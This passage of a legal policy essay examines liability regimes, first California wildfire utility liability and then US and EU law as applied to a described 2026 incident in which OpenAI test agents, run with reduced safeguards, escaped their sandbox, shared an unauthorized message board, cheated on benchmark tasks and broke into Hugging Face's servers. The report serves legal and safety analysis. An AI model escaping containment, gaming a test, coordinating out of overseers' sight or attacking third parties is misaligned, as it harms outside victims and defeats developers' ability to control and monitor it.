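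In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom tried to pass a version of these ideas before the legislative session ended. Under his plan, insurers would have covered more of the property damage, victims would have been paid sooner, and chief executives would have lost their bonuses if their company caused a fire that did more than $1 billion of damage. The three utilities supported the plan. Insurers called it a bailout, lawyers for victims objected to lower fees, and local governments wanted the full cost of rebuilding roads and other infrastructure. Survivors feared lower payments and complained that the details were secret. Newsom's side replied that survivors would do worse if another utility went bankrupt, and that hedge funds were taking a share of the money.

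The bill failed at the end of the session (Walters, 2026, *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot*). Newsom asked the CPUC for another assessment, and it concluded that the existing system was "not sustainable". One utility responded to the bill's failure by postponing $2 billion of spending, including renewable energy projects and connections for new customers, according to Taylor's *California regulator calls wildfire liability system 'not sustainable' after reform deal fails*. That may show how much liability affects investment, but the company had supported the deal and had an interest in making the bill's failure look harmful.

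A coalition of 23 organizations, including consumer and survivor groups, disputes the regulators' account. It objected that the Earthquake Authority had avoided blaming utilities for misconduct behind many of the major fires of the past decade, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Wildfire survivors, consumer and environmental groups slam state report*. Jamie Court, Consumer Watchdog's president, argued that shareholders should pay when a utility's negligence starts a fire, and criticized the CPUC's oversight of the companies.

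The coalition has a point about whom the study heard from. The Earthquake Authority counted 28 submissions and meetings with electric companies, 16 with survivors' groups and only three with claimants' lawyers. The study's list of options also does little to distinguish a utility that did everything right from one like PG&E, which ignored decades of warnings. Ending punitive damages would mostly help utilities like PG&E, because careful companies rarely have to pay them. The Affordable Energy Campaign (2025) took a middle position, accepting that liability might shift away from utilities, but only if other reforms gave them a reason to spend money on effective precautions.

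### States that require negligence

California is the only state that applies this form of strict liability to privately owned utilities. Elsewhere in the West, victims must show that the utility was at least negligent, and some states have recently made that harder. In Utah, a court cannot find a utility negligent if the utility had a wildfire plan and had completed the planned work where the fire began. Wyoming presumes that a utility with an approved plan was prudent. Montana generally allows punitive damages only for gross negligence or intentional conduct.

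Utah's rule gives a utility a clear reason to finish the work in its plan but no reason to look for dangers the plan missed. If one of those dangers starts a fire, homeowners and their insurers bear the loss.

A utility's liability can be large even when victims must prove negligence. PacifiCorp left its power lines on during a windstorm that spread fires across western Oregon on Labor Day in 2020, and in 2023 a jury found the company grossly negligent. The victims could not use inverse condemnation, but they could seek punitive damages and compensation for emotional distress as well as for their homes. The Earthquake Authority cites the case as evidence that a utility can face ruinous claims under ordinary tort law. A California utility in the same position would have owed compensation for the houses whether or not it was negligent, so the choice of rule matters most when a fire starts despite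 reasonable care.

### Did strict liability make power lines safer?

Utilities have spent more on prevention since 2019. By the end of 2025, PG&E had buried 1,000 miles of its lines, and Edison had put insulating covers on more than 6,000 miles. The companies also cut down trees, installed weather stations and cameras, and shut off the power in dangerous winds. PG&E applied more sensitive safety settings to about 47,000 miles of line. These cut the power within a fraction of a second when a branch or other object touches a wire, before the wire can throw many sparks. The settings cost far less per mile than burying a line, but they cause more power cuts for customers.

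The CPUC reports that electrical equipment caused about 9% of California's wildfires in 2012–2021 and about 6% in 2022–2024. The drop is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement. The share could fall simply because other fires became more common. For example, 90 electrical fires are 9% of 1,000 fires but only 6% of 1,500. The second period covers only three years, and the CPUC acknowledges that weather strongly affects the annual figures. The share also counts small and large fires equally. In 2011–2020 power lines started about 9% of fires but four of the 11 most destructive, so preventing a few ignitions on very windy days could matter more than a large drop in the total. The Eaton Fire happened after 2024, so neither figure includes it.

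Even if the whole decline is real, strict liability may not have caused it. The 1999 Barham decision made Edison liable without fault, yet PG&E kept neglecting its old lines for most of the next two decades. The state's safety rules were also weak during that time. The California State Assembly found that the utilities rarely updated their early fire-prevention plans, which contained little evidence that the precautions worked.

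From 2018, utilities in dangerous areas had to submit detailed prevention plans. In 2019 the state created an agency to check their work and made access to the wildfire fund depend on safety certificates. PG&E's bankruptcy that year also showed investors how much a fire could cost them. All of these could have led to more spending on safety. But the 2019 law reduced the amount that shareholders were likely to pay, by presuming that certified utilities behave reasonably and capping what they owe if they don't. If ignitions fell after that, regulation was probably part of the reason, though fear of another bankruptcy may have mattered just as much.

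The best way to measure the effect of strict liability would be to compare similar utilities under the same safety rules, some strictly liable and some not. That comparison isn't possible within California, because its public and private utilities are both strictly liable. Other western states don't use strict liability, but their weather, vegetation and power lines differ from California's, and many have also begun to require prevention plans.

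The CPUC believes that strict liability has led utilities to spend too much by trying to prevent every possible fire at almost any cost. In theory, strict liability should not have this effect. If burying a line costs $50 million and would prevent $20 million of expected harm, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes is still better off leaving the line above ground and paying for any fires. Utilities may choose differently because of how they recover their costs. Customers usually pay for buried lines over several decades, with a return for shareholders, whereas the company may have to bear some of the cost of a fire itself. The CPUC estimates that burying a mile of line costs between $2.3 million and $5.6 million, so the return can be large.

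SB 254 addresses part of this problem. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, the law bans large utilities from adding a further $6 billion of wildfire spending to the investments on which shareholders earn a return. It also requires the CPUC to consider the cost of a prevention plan before the plan becomes final. Previously, a separate agency approved the plans on safety grounds alone, and the CPUC often reviewed the costs years after the companies had done the work.

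Liability can also discourage companies from sharing safety information. The Earthquake Authority found that utilities hesitate to tell regulators or one another about near misses, partly because victims' lawyers could use the information against them. It suggested copying NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which protects people who report problems in good faith but not those who break rules deliberately. Negligence probably creates more of this reluctance than strict liability does, since a record of earlier near misses helps prove that a company knew about a danger. Inverse condemnation removes the need for that proof in claims for property damage, but not in claims for personal injury.

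## What the law does now when an AI system causes harm

A record of near misses also matters in the best-documented AI accident so far, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision) to attack another company, but weeks earlier OpenAI staff had seen some agents get around their restrictions. American law gives the victim of such a breach several possible claims, though each has at least one requirement that would be hard to meet.

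### What happened and what OpenAI knew

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure what the models could do, it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and it meant to keep them off the internet. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer on 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks got online anyway and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Most already had an answer obtained by cheating, but they expected the test to check how they had got it. The test didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

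The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorized message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. About 700 agents took part in the attack itself, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

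OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.
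- By 8 July agents were online again, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Accounts differ on how the company discovered the breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it then traced the breach to its agents and notified Hugging Face. In either case, the attack had ended days before anyone at OpenAI realized where it had come from.

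### Would a negligence claim succeed?

Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Hugging Face would therefore probably have to prove negligence. It should have little difficulty showing that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, because the case resembles van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical about a worm that escaped from a company's tests and damaged other people's machines. The parties would argue mainly about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach and which precautions it should have taken.

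Calo also said, in a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, that negligence could be hard to prove when a model does something harmful for the first time. This helps OpenAI less because agents had already reached the internet in May, before the incident at Hugging Face, and OpenAI was testing them on hacking with some of the usual safeguards off. A defendant needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, not who the victim will be or how it will happen. By July, another escape was not hard to predict, even though the first may have been.

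OpenAI probably couldn't defend itself well by saying its leaders didn't know, because courts usually treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company. A plaintiff would have more trouble getting evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The most important warnings came before that, and the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI. In a lawsuit, Hugging Face could demand internal messages and question staff under oath. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the security of its tests and that the company ignored them.

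The simplest precaution OpenAI could have taken was to stop the test after the June alert. The company's report says that "some early signals" could have led it to respond earlier, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". That is not an admission of negligence, because a court would judge the decision by what OpenAI knew or should have known at the time.

A plaintiff could build a stronger argument on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI was already using these guardrails elsewhere, so using them here too would presumably have been a small burden. The company could reply that it had reduced the safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities. That reply is reasonable for safeguards that stop a model from acting, but weaker for a monitor that only alerts a person,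 because such a monitor doesn't prevent the model from showing what it can do.

OpenAI has since isolated its models more strictly, monitored them more closely and begun regular automated security tests. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use such later improvements to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. This rule doesn't cover the guardrails OpenAI already had before the breach.

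OpenAI could also argue that other AI companies have the same problem. Its spokesman called the problem one "identified by every major AI lab", and Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their models hacked real systems during tests. Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find a company negligent. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

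A plaintiff doesn't always need to know what went wrong inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. A judge might similarly infer fault when an AI agent escapes from a supposedly sealed test, though courts have much less experience of what usually causes such escapes.

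Causation is more uncertain. Hugging Face would have to show that a precaution OpenAI failed to take would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI could argue that the agents would have found another way out anyway, since they got back online after it had closed some gaps in July. But if OpenAI couldn't contain the agents, a jury might conclude that it should not have run the test. OpenAI could also blame weaknesses in Hugging Face's security. In California, this would reduce the damages by Hugging Face's share of the fault but would not defeat the claim.

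The last difficulty is which losses the law compensates. Hugging Face could claim for investigating the attack and repairing its systems, but OpenAI might object that these are purely financial losses. Negligence law generally doesn't compensate strangers for such losses unless the defendant has also injured them or damaged their property, and courts disagree about whether data is property. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied this limit to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove away thousands of residents. The businesses could not recover their losses because they had suffered no physical damage.

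This limit could greatly reduce what a developer owes after a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent destroys $50 million of servers, and businesses that relied on them lose $950 million in sales. If the developer had no contract with those businesses, it might have to pay only for the servers, which is 5% of the total loss, even if it was plainly careless. Strict liability wouldn't necessarily change this, because a law can remove the need to prove fault without expanding the kinds of loss that victims can claim.

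### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out OpenAI's most obvious defence, that the agents acted on their own.

Axios describes a case in Australia in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If this happened in California and that person sued, neither the man nor the developer could use the defense that the agent had decided on its own to hack the system.

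However, AB 316 does not make either of them liable. The plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI could not tell a California jury that its agents were responsible and it was not, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agents to behave as they did. The two arguments may rely on much of the same evidence, so the law probably changes fewer verdicts than its wording suggests.

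### Product liability and the *Garcia* case

Product liability fits the Hugging Face breach badly because it applies to businesses that put products on the market. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial, but OpenAI was running it in its own test with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face also wasn't acting as OpenAI's customer, but that matters less, since a bystander hit by a car with defective brakes can sue the manufacturer.

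The gap matters for frontier AI because a developer may run its most capable models internally for months before selling them. A victim of an accident during that time would probably have to rely on a negligence claim.

Once a company releases a model, the difficulty is deciding whether software that talks to people counts as a product. The leading case is Garcia v Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. Tech Justice Law, which represented her, describes her suit on its page *Ensuring AI Safety* as the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google.

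In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages. That treatment did not extend to the ideas and expressions in the conversations, because courts have long refused to apply product liability to the contents of books and films. For example, a reader injured by bad advice in a book generally cannot sue the publisher for selling a defective product.

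The defendants had also argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage. The Indian Express reports this as a ruling that the words were not protected speech, which overstates the decision. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other judges can follow the ruling but are not bound by it.

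The problem of speech may be easier to overcome in cases of catastrophic accidents. If an AI agent wrecks a plaintiff's servers, the plaintiff can sue over what the agent did, without relying on the ideas in anything the agent wrote. But the plaintiff would usually still have to prove a design defect, which is little easier than proving negligence.

A 2025 shooting at Florida State University killed two people. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims, arguing that established law does not recognize them.

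### Suing under the hacking laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, also lets victims sue. A company can usually sue if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year, including what it spent investigating the attack and restoring its systems. Hugging Face should easily meet that threshold, and suing under the Act would avoid some of the difficulty of recovering financial losses under negligence law.

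Like a prosecutor, it would still have to show that OpenAI accessed its computers intentionally, though it would face a lower standard of proof.

Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI intended its agents to hack, because the test measured their ability to do so. OpenAI would answer that it intended them to hack only practice targets. When a company sends a program to copy data from a website that has barred it, a person has chosen that website, but no person chose Hugging Face. Hugging Face also could not easily attribute the agents' own apparent intentions to OpenAI. An employer is often liable for an employee's deliberate wrongs, but American law treats computer programs as tools, not as employees or legal agents.

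The Act also bars civil suits for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A claim under the Act would be much stronger if staff had noticed the agents inside Hugging Face's servers and let them continue. Perversely, a developer that monitors its models closely is more likely to have that knowledge than one that does not, though failing to monitor them would make it more vulnerable to a negligence claim.

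### The cases and investigations so far

Hugging Face has the clearest grounds to sue OpenAI, but it indicated that it would not. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. Tort law depends on victims to bring cases, and a victim may have commercial reasons not to sue, or may prefer to cooperate. As a result, the most informative negligence case about frontier AI may never reach a judge. Others have tried different legal theories.

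| Who is acting | Legal basis | What they want | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | California's unfair competition law | An order against unauthorized access, and safer development | Sued on 29 September 2026 |
| Florida's attorney general | Consumer protection and other state law | Limits on ChatGPT and on developing new models | Requested a temporary injunction on 28 September 2026 |
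| California's attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, profits and penalties | Sued on 16 November 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection | Information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Issued subpoenas in October 2026 |

No one in these cases is seeking compensation for Hugging Face. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for the breach.

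The nonprofit's suit has two weaknesses. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) explains that the suit relies on a state law against intentionally accessing computers without authorization, so it faces the same problem of intent as a federal claim. The second weakness is that a private plaintiff under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and the group says that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it. It claims instead that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit", could answer that the group educates people about dangerous technology anyway.

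Florida's case began in June 2026 and is mostly about ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. A federal judge returned it to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The state then cited the Hugging Face breach in asking for a temporary order that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state claims it needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, without separately proving irreparable harm. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request in October but no ruling. A judge may hesitate to use a consumer law to stop a California company's research when the best evidence that the research is dangerous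 is an attack on another technology company.

The FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. A group of 15 states also demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

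California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further in his complaint, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for an industry-wide problem.

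As part of his case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as secure and closely monitored. If he won on that claim alone, developers could reduce their legal risk by promising less, without making their tests safer.

A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably harms or threatens a whole community, such as polluting a river. According to IBTimes UK, California argues in its public nuisance claim that unsafe tests could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than they are worth to society. A court makes a similar comparison in a negligence case. But in a nuisance case the state doesn't need a particular victim to sue, and it can ask a judge to stop the danger before anything worse happens. Defendants can also face large bills, as in 2017, when a California appeals court upheld an order making former sellers of lead paint pay to remove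 the hazard from old houses.

The penalties are likely to matter less than the court's orders. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named OpenAI companies would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, for instance by the number of people who received a misleading statement.

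### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but these deal mainly with transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover models they use only internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

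Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under one part of the definition of such an incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody, and the Hugging Face breach did neither. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the breach qualified.

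Only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans. They must report incidents within 72 hours. The act leaves enforcement to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

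Neither law creates strict liability or gives victims of an AI accident a new right to compensation, although other bills would. Both laws could still help a victim who sues for negligence. A developer's published plan shows which risks it knew about and which precautions it considered workable. If the developer broke its own plan, the victim could cite this as evidence of carelessness. In California, breaking a safety statute can also create a presumption of negligence, but only if the victim shows that the legislature meant the statute to prevent this kind of harm. To reduce its exposure to such lawsuits, a developer might promise as little in its plan as the law allows.

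### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, the victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member country implements it through its own law, so details can vary.

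The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still debating the question. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety.

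Victims can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. For example, if a defective AI assistant wipes a family's photographs, the manufacturer may have to pay to recover them. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes, and it gives only people, not companies, a right to compensation.

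Two rules make proof easier, which could help a victim who has no access to a model's training records. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the victim may need to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

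The directive still lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member countries may restrict this defence, but where it remains, a developer could use it after an unprecedented failure, the kind that worries people most about frontier AI.

Hugging Face could not have claimed under the new rules even if the breach had happened in Europe after they took effect, because it is a company, its servers were for professional use, and OpenAI had never put the main model on the market.

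In 2022 the European Commission made a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped businesses in that position bring claims based on fault. In certain cases, once the victim had shown that the defendant broke a duty of care, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. If an escaped agent damages a European company's systems, the company must therefore rely largely on its own country's law of fault, and may have to prove exactly which of the developer's mistakes let the agent escape.

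## The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to identify the developer's mistake. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims need this rule because outsiders cannot see the important decisions that a few laboratories make about a model's design, training and safeguards. Porcaro adds that a negligence case can require judges and juries to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care would have been.

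Proving negligence is difficult, but not the "impossible burden" the Institute calls it. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages, and OpenAI has itself published some of the most damaging evidence about the Hugging Face breach. A legislature could also address the difficulty without imposing strict liability, by presuming that the developer was careless and letting it prove otherwise, much as the European directive presumes a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence. A developer that had been careful would then win its case, so making it pay requires a reason other than the difficulty of proof.

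Henson finds an argument for strict liability in the commentary to the Second Restatement, which says that someone who creates an abnormal risk to their neighbours for their own purposes should compensate them for the harm, so that the enterprise is "required to pay its way". In her view, AI companies keep the profits of a dangerous technology and leave other people to bear the cost of injuries.

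Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, makes an economic version of this argument, describing the risk from frontier AI as a negative externality, a cost that falls on outsiders and that a company can therefore ignore. The standard remedy is to make the company bear the cost. A tax does this well for climate change, because every ton of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount of harm, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks AI is the opposite, because nobody can calculate in advance how much to tax a training run, but investigators will often be able to trace a disaster caused by a model to one company. It therefore makes more sense to charge the company for the harm once it happens.

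### Whether to release at all

In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to release a model, spending $10 million on testing and safeguards reduces the expected harm from $200 million to $80 million. Suppose the release would earn the developer $60 million before the cost of those precautions.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the release | $60 million | $60 million |
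| Cost of reasonable care | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Expected damages to victims | None | −$80 million |
| Expected result for the developer | $50 million profit | $30 million loss |

Under negligence, the careful developer releases the model and expects to keep $50 million, while the victims bear the remaining $80 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $30 million, so it holds the model back. If the $60 million reflects the release's full value to society, holding back is also better for society, because the release would cost $90 million in precautions and expected harm.

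The economist Steven Shavell published the general form of this argument in 1980. He distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which he called the level of activity. Negligence law controls care reasonably well but mostly leaves the level of activity alone. Weil illustrates this with a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining a developer's tests and safeguards but not its decision to build or release the model.

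In principle, negligence law can reach that decision. According to the Second Restatement's commentary, if an activity's value doesn't justify its risk, merely carrying it on may be negligent. A court that knew all the figures in the example could find the release itself careless. In practice, courts would have to estimate the total benefits and dangers of a new technology, which they rarely try to do. They would find it easier to judge a narrower decision, such as OpenAI's choice to continue a test after an alert. Shavell's argument therefore matters most when a developer has had no specific warning.

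Strict liability still allows some risky releases. If the model would earn $100 million, the developer would still expect to make $10 million after paying for precautions and damages, and would go ahead. Weil's main reply to the worry that strict liability would hold back innovation is that a developer whose product is worth more than the harm it does can afford to pay for that harm, if necessary by charging customers more. This reply depends on the developer's earnings capturing most of the benefits, and supporters of a negligence rule point out that outsiders may benefit too.

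Negligence and strict liability should lead to the same level of care if courts apply the Hand test perfectly. They differ when the best precaution is one that no court has heard of. Suppose that for $5 million the developer could invent a new kind of monitor, which would cut the remaining expected harm from $80 million to $40 million. Under negligence, the developer has no financial reason to try, because a victim can't easily fault it for lacking something that doesn't exist. Under strict liability, the monitor turns a $30 million loss into a $5 million profit, so the developer does the research and then releases a safer model.

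Weil emphasizes this because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliable. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall contributed to the harm. Weil pointed out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that Anthropic had described those best practices as still "the subject of original scientific research". A developer could follow all of them and still release a model that someone uses to shut down a city's power grid. Weil (2024) made a similar complaint about the bill itself in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*. He feared that companies would focus on meeting its formal requirements instead of working out how to make their systems safe.

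All of this depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. If its managers think the chance of a $20 billion disaster is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, they will put the expected harm at only $2 million. Even under strict liability, they will then release the model without spending the $10 million on precautions. Weil would make insurance compulsory, so that overconfident developers would first have to convince a more cautious insurer. Strict liability also has less effect on a developer that could never pay $20 billion.

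Some harm is too indirect for any lawsuit. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model that anyone can download and modify. If terrorists use a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But the release might instead help Chinese laboratories catch up, which might push OpenAI to rush out a dangerous model. Nobody could sue Meta for a disaster caused by OpenAI's model. Weil therefore accepts that governments need other policies, such as subsidies for safety research and possibly direct regulation of open models, but he wants liability to be the main one. Ramakrishnan, one of the scholars he was answering, concludes that regulation before any harm occurs is urgently needed.

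### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Courts could make developers strictly liable without new legislation if they decided that frontier AI development was abnormally dangerous. Under the Second Restatement, they would weigh the six factors in section 520. According to Henson, a judge doesn't need to find all six, but one alone is not enough. Most courts start with the third factor, whether reasonable care can remove the danger, because if it can, they usually see no reason to abandon negligence.

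The best-known decision on this point is Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid (1990). In 1979 a tank car carrying acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The railroad that ran the yard had to pay almost $1 million for the clean-up and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, refused to apply strict liability. He reasoned that the leak was caused by poor maintenance or inspection of the car, not by the chemical eating through it, and that the law of negligence could deal with such carelessness. As Henson quotes him, negligence works when "the hazards of an activity can be avoided by being careful".

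Posner accepted Shavell's point that the case for strict liability is stronger when the way to prevent accidents is to move an activity, change it or do less of it. The railroad argued that dangerous chemicals should not pass through big cities, but Posner doubted that sending them on longer routes around cities would be any safer.

His reasoning is a problem for Porcaro's main example, the OpenAI breach. Porcaro calls it a perfect illustration of an ultrahazardous activity and stresses that the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards. If the usual safeguards would have caught the agents, the accident resembles the leaking tank car, and negligence should be enough. An agent that escaped despite every precaution known at the time would be a much better example. Weil's claim that nobody knows how to make such systems safe suggests that this could happen. The Restatement requires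 only that the danger remain after all reasonable care, not that no conceivable precaution could remove it.

Henson's test case has a similar weakness. She applies the factors to software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. It chose them by predicting what they would cost, and because Black patients had historically spent less on healthcare, it passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Researchers told the manufacturer and worked with it on a different prediction, which reduced the bias by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as evidence of a danger that care can't eliminate, but after one attempt at a repair, nobody could know how much of it was unavoidable. The episode could also show that careful testing finds and fixes most of the problem.

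The first factor is whether the activity carries a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings. Porcaro points to the models' growing skill at breaking into computers, and the Future of Life Institute points to the possibility that a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. A developer could reply that no AI accident has yet killed large numbers of people, and that most of the hacking so far has exposed data without physically damaging anything. Porcaro concedes that courts applying this doctrine have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, but he thinks they could stretch the doctrine, especially if a cyberattack also did physical harm.

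Supporters have a stronger argument on the second factor, the likelihood that any harm will be great. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company whose chief executive signed it would find it awkward to tell a judge that the worst outcomes are trivial. But the statement doesn't measure the risk, and a judge would probably want evidence about the particular models or tests in the case.

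Supporters and critics disagree most directly about common usage. Weil considers it clear that training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is not common, since very few companies do it. But the Third Restatement's commentary treats the supply of electricity as common usage even if a single company runs all the wires in a town, because the wires reach nearly every building. This is partly why power companies generally escape this form of strict liability. A court could reason similarly about AI models that large numbers of people use every day.

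Henson accepts that predictive software is widespread. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools like the one she studied to about 200 million Americans a year. She argues that people haven't accepted the risk, because they often don't know that they are dealing with AI. In one survey, only 30% of Americans recognized all six everyday examples of it. Her argument is reasonable for software hidden in a hospital, but weaker for a chatbot that people deliberately open. Henson would drop the common-usage factor for AI. Shavell went further in 2018, arguing that the law should drop it for every dangerous activity, since a common one can do far more harm in total than a rare one. His economic logic is sound, but a court that follows the Third Restatement can't ignore the requirement.

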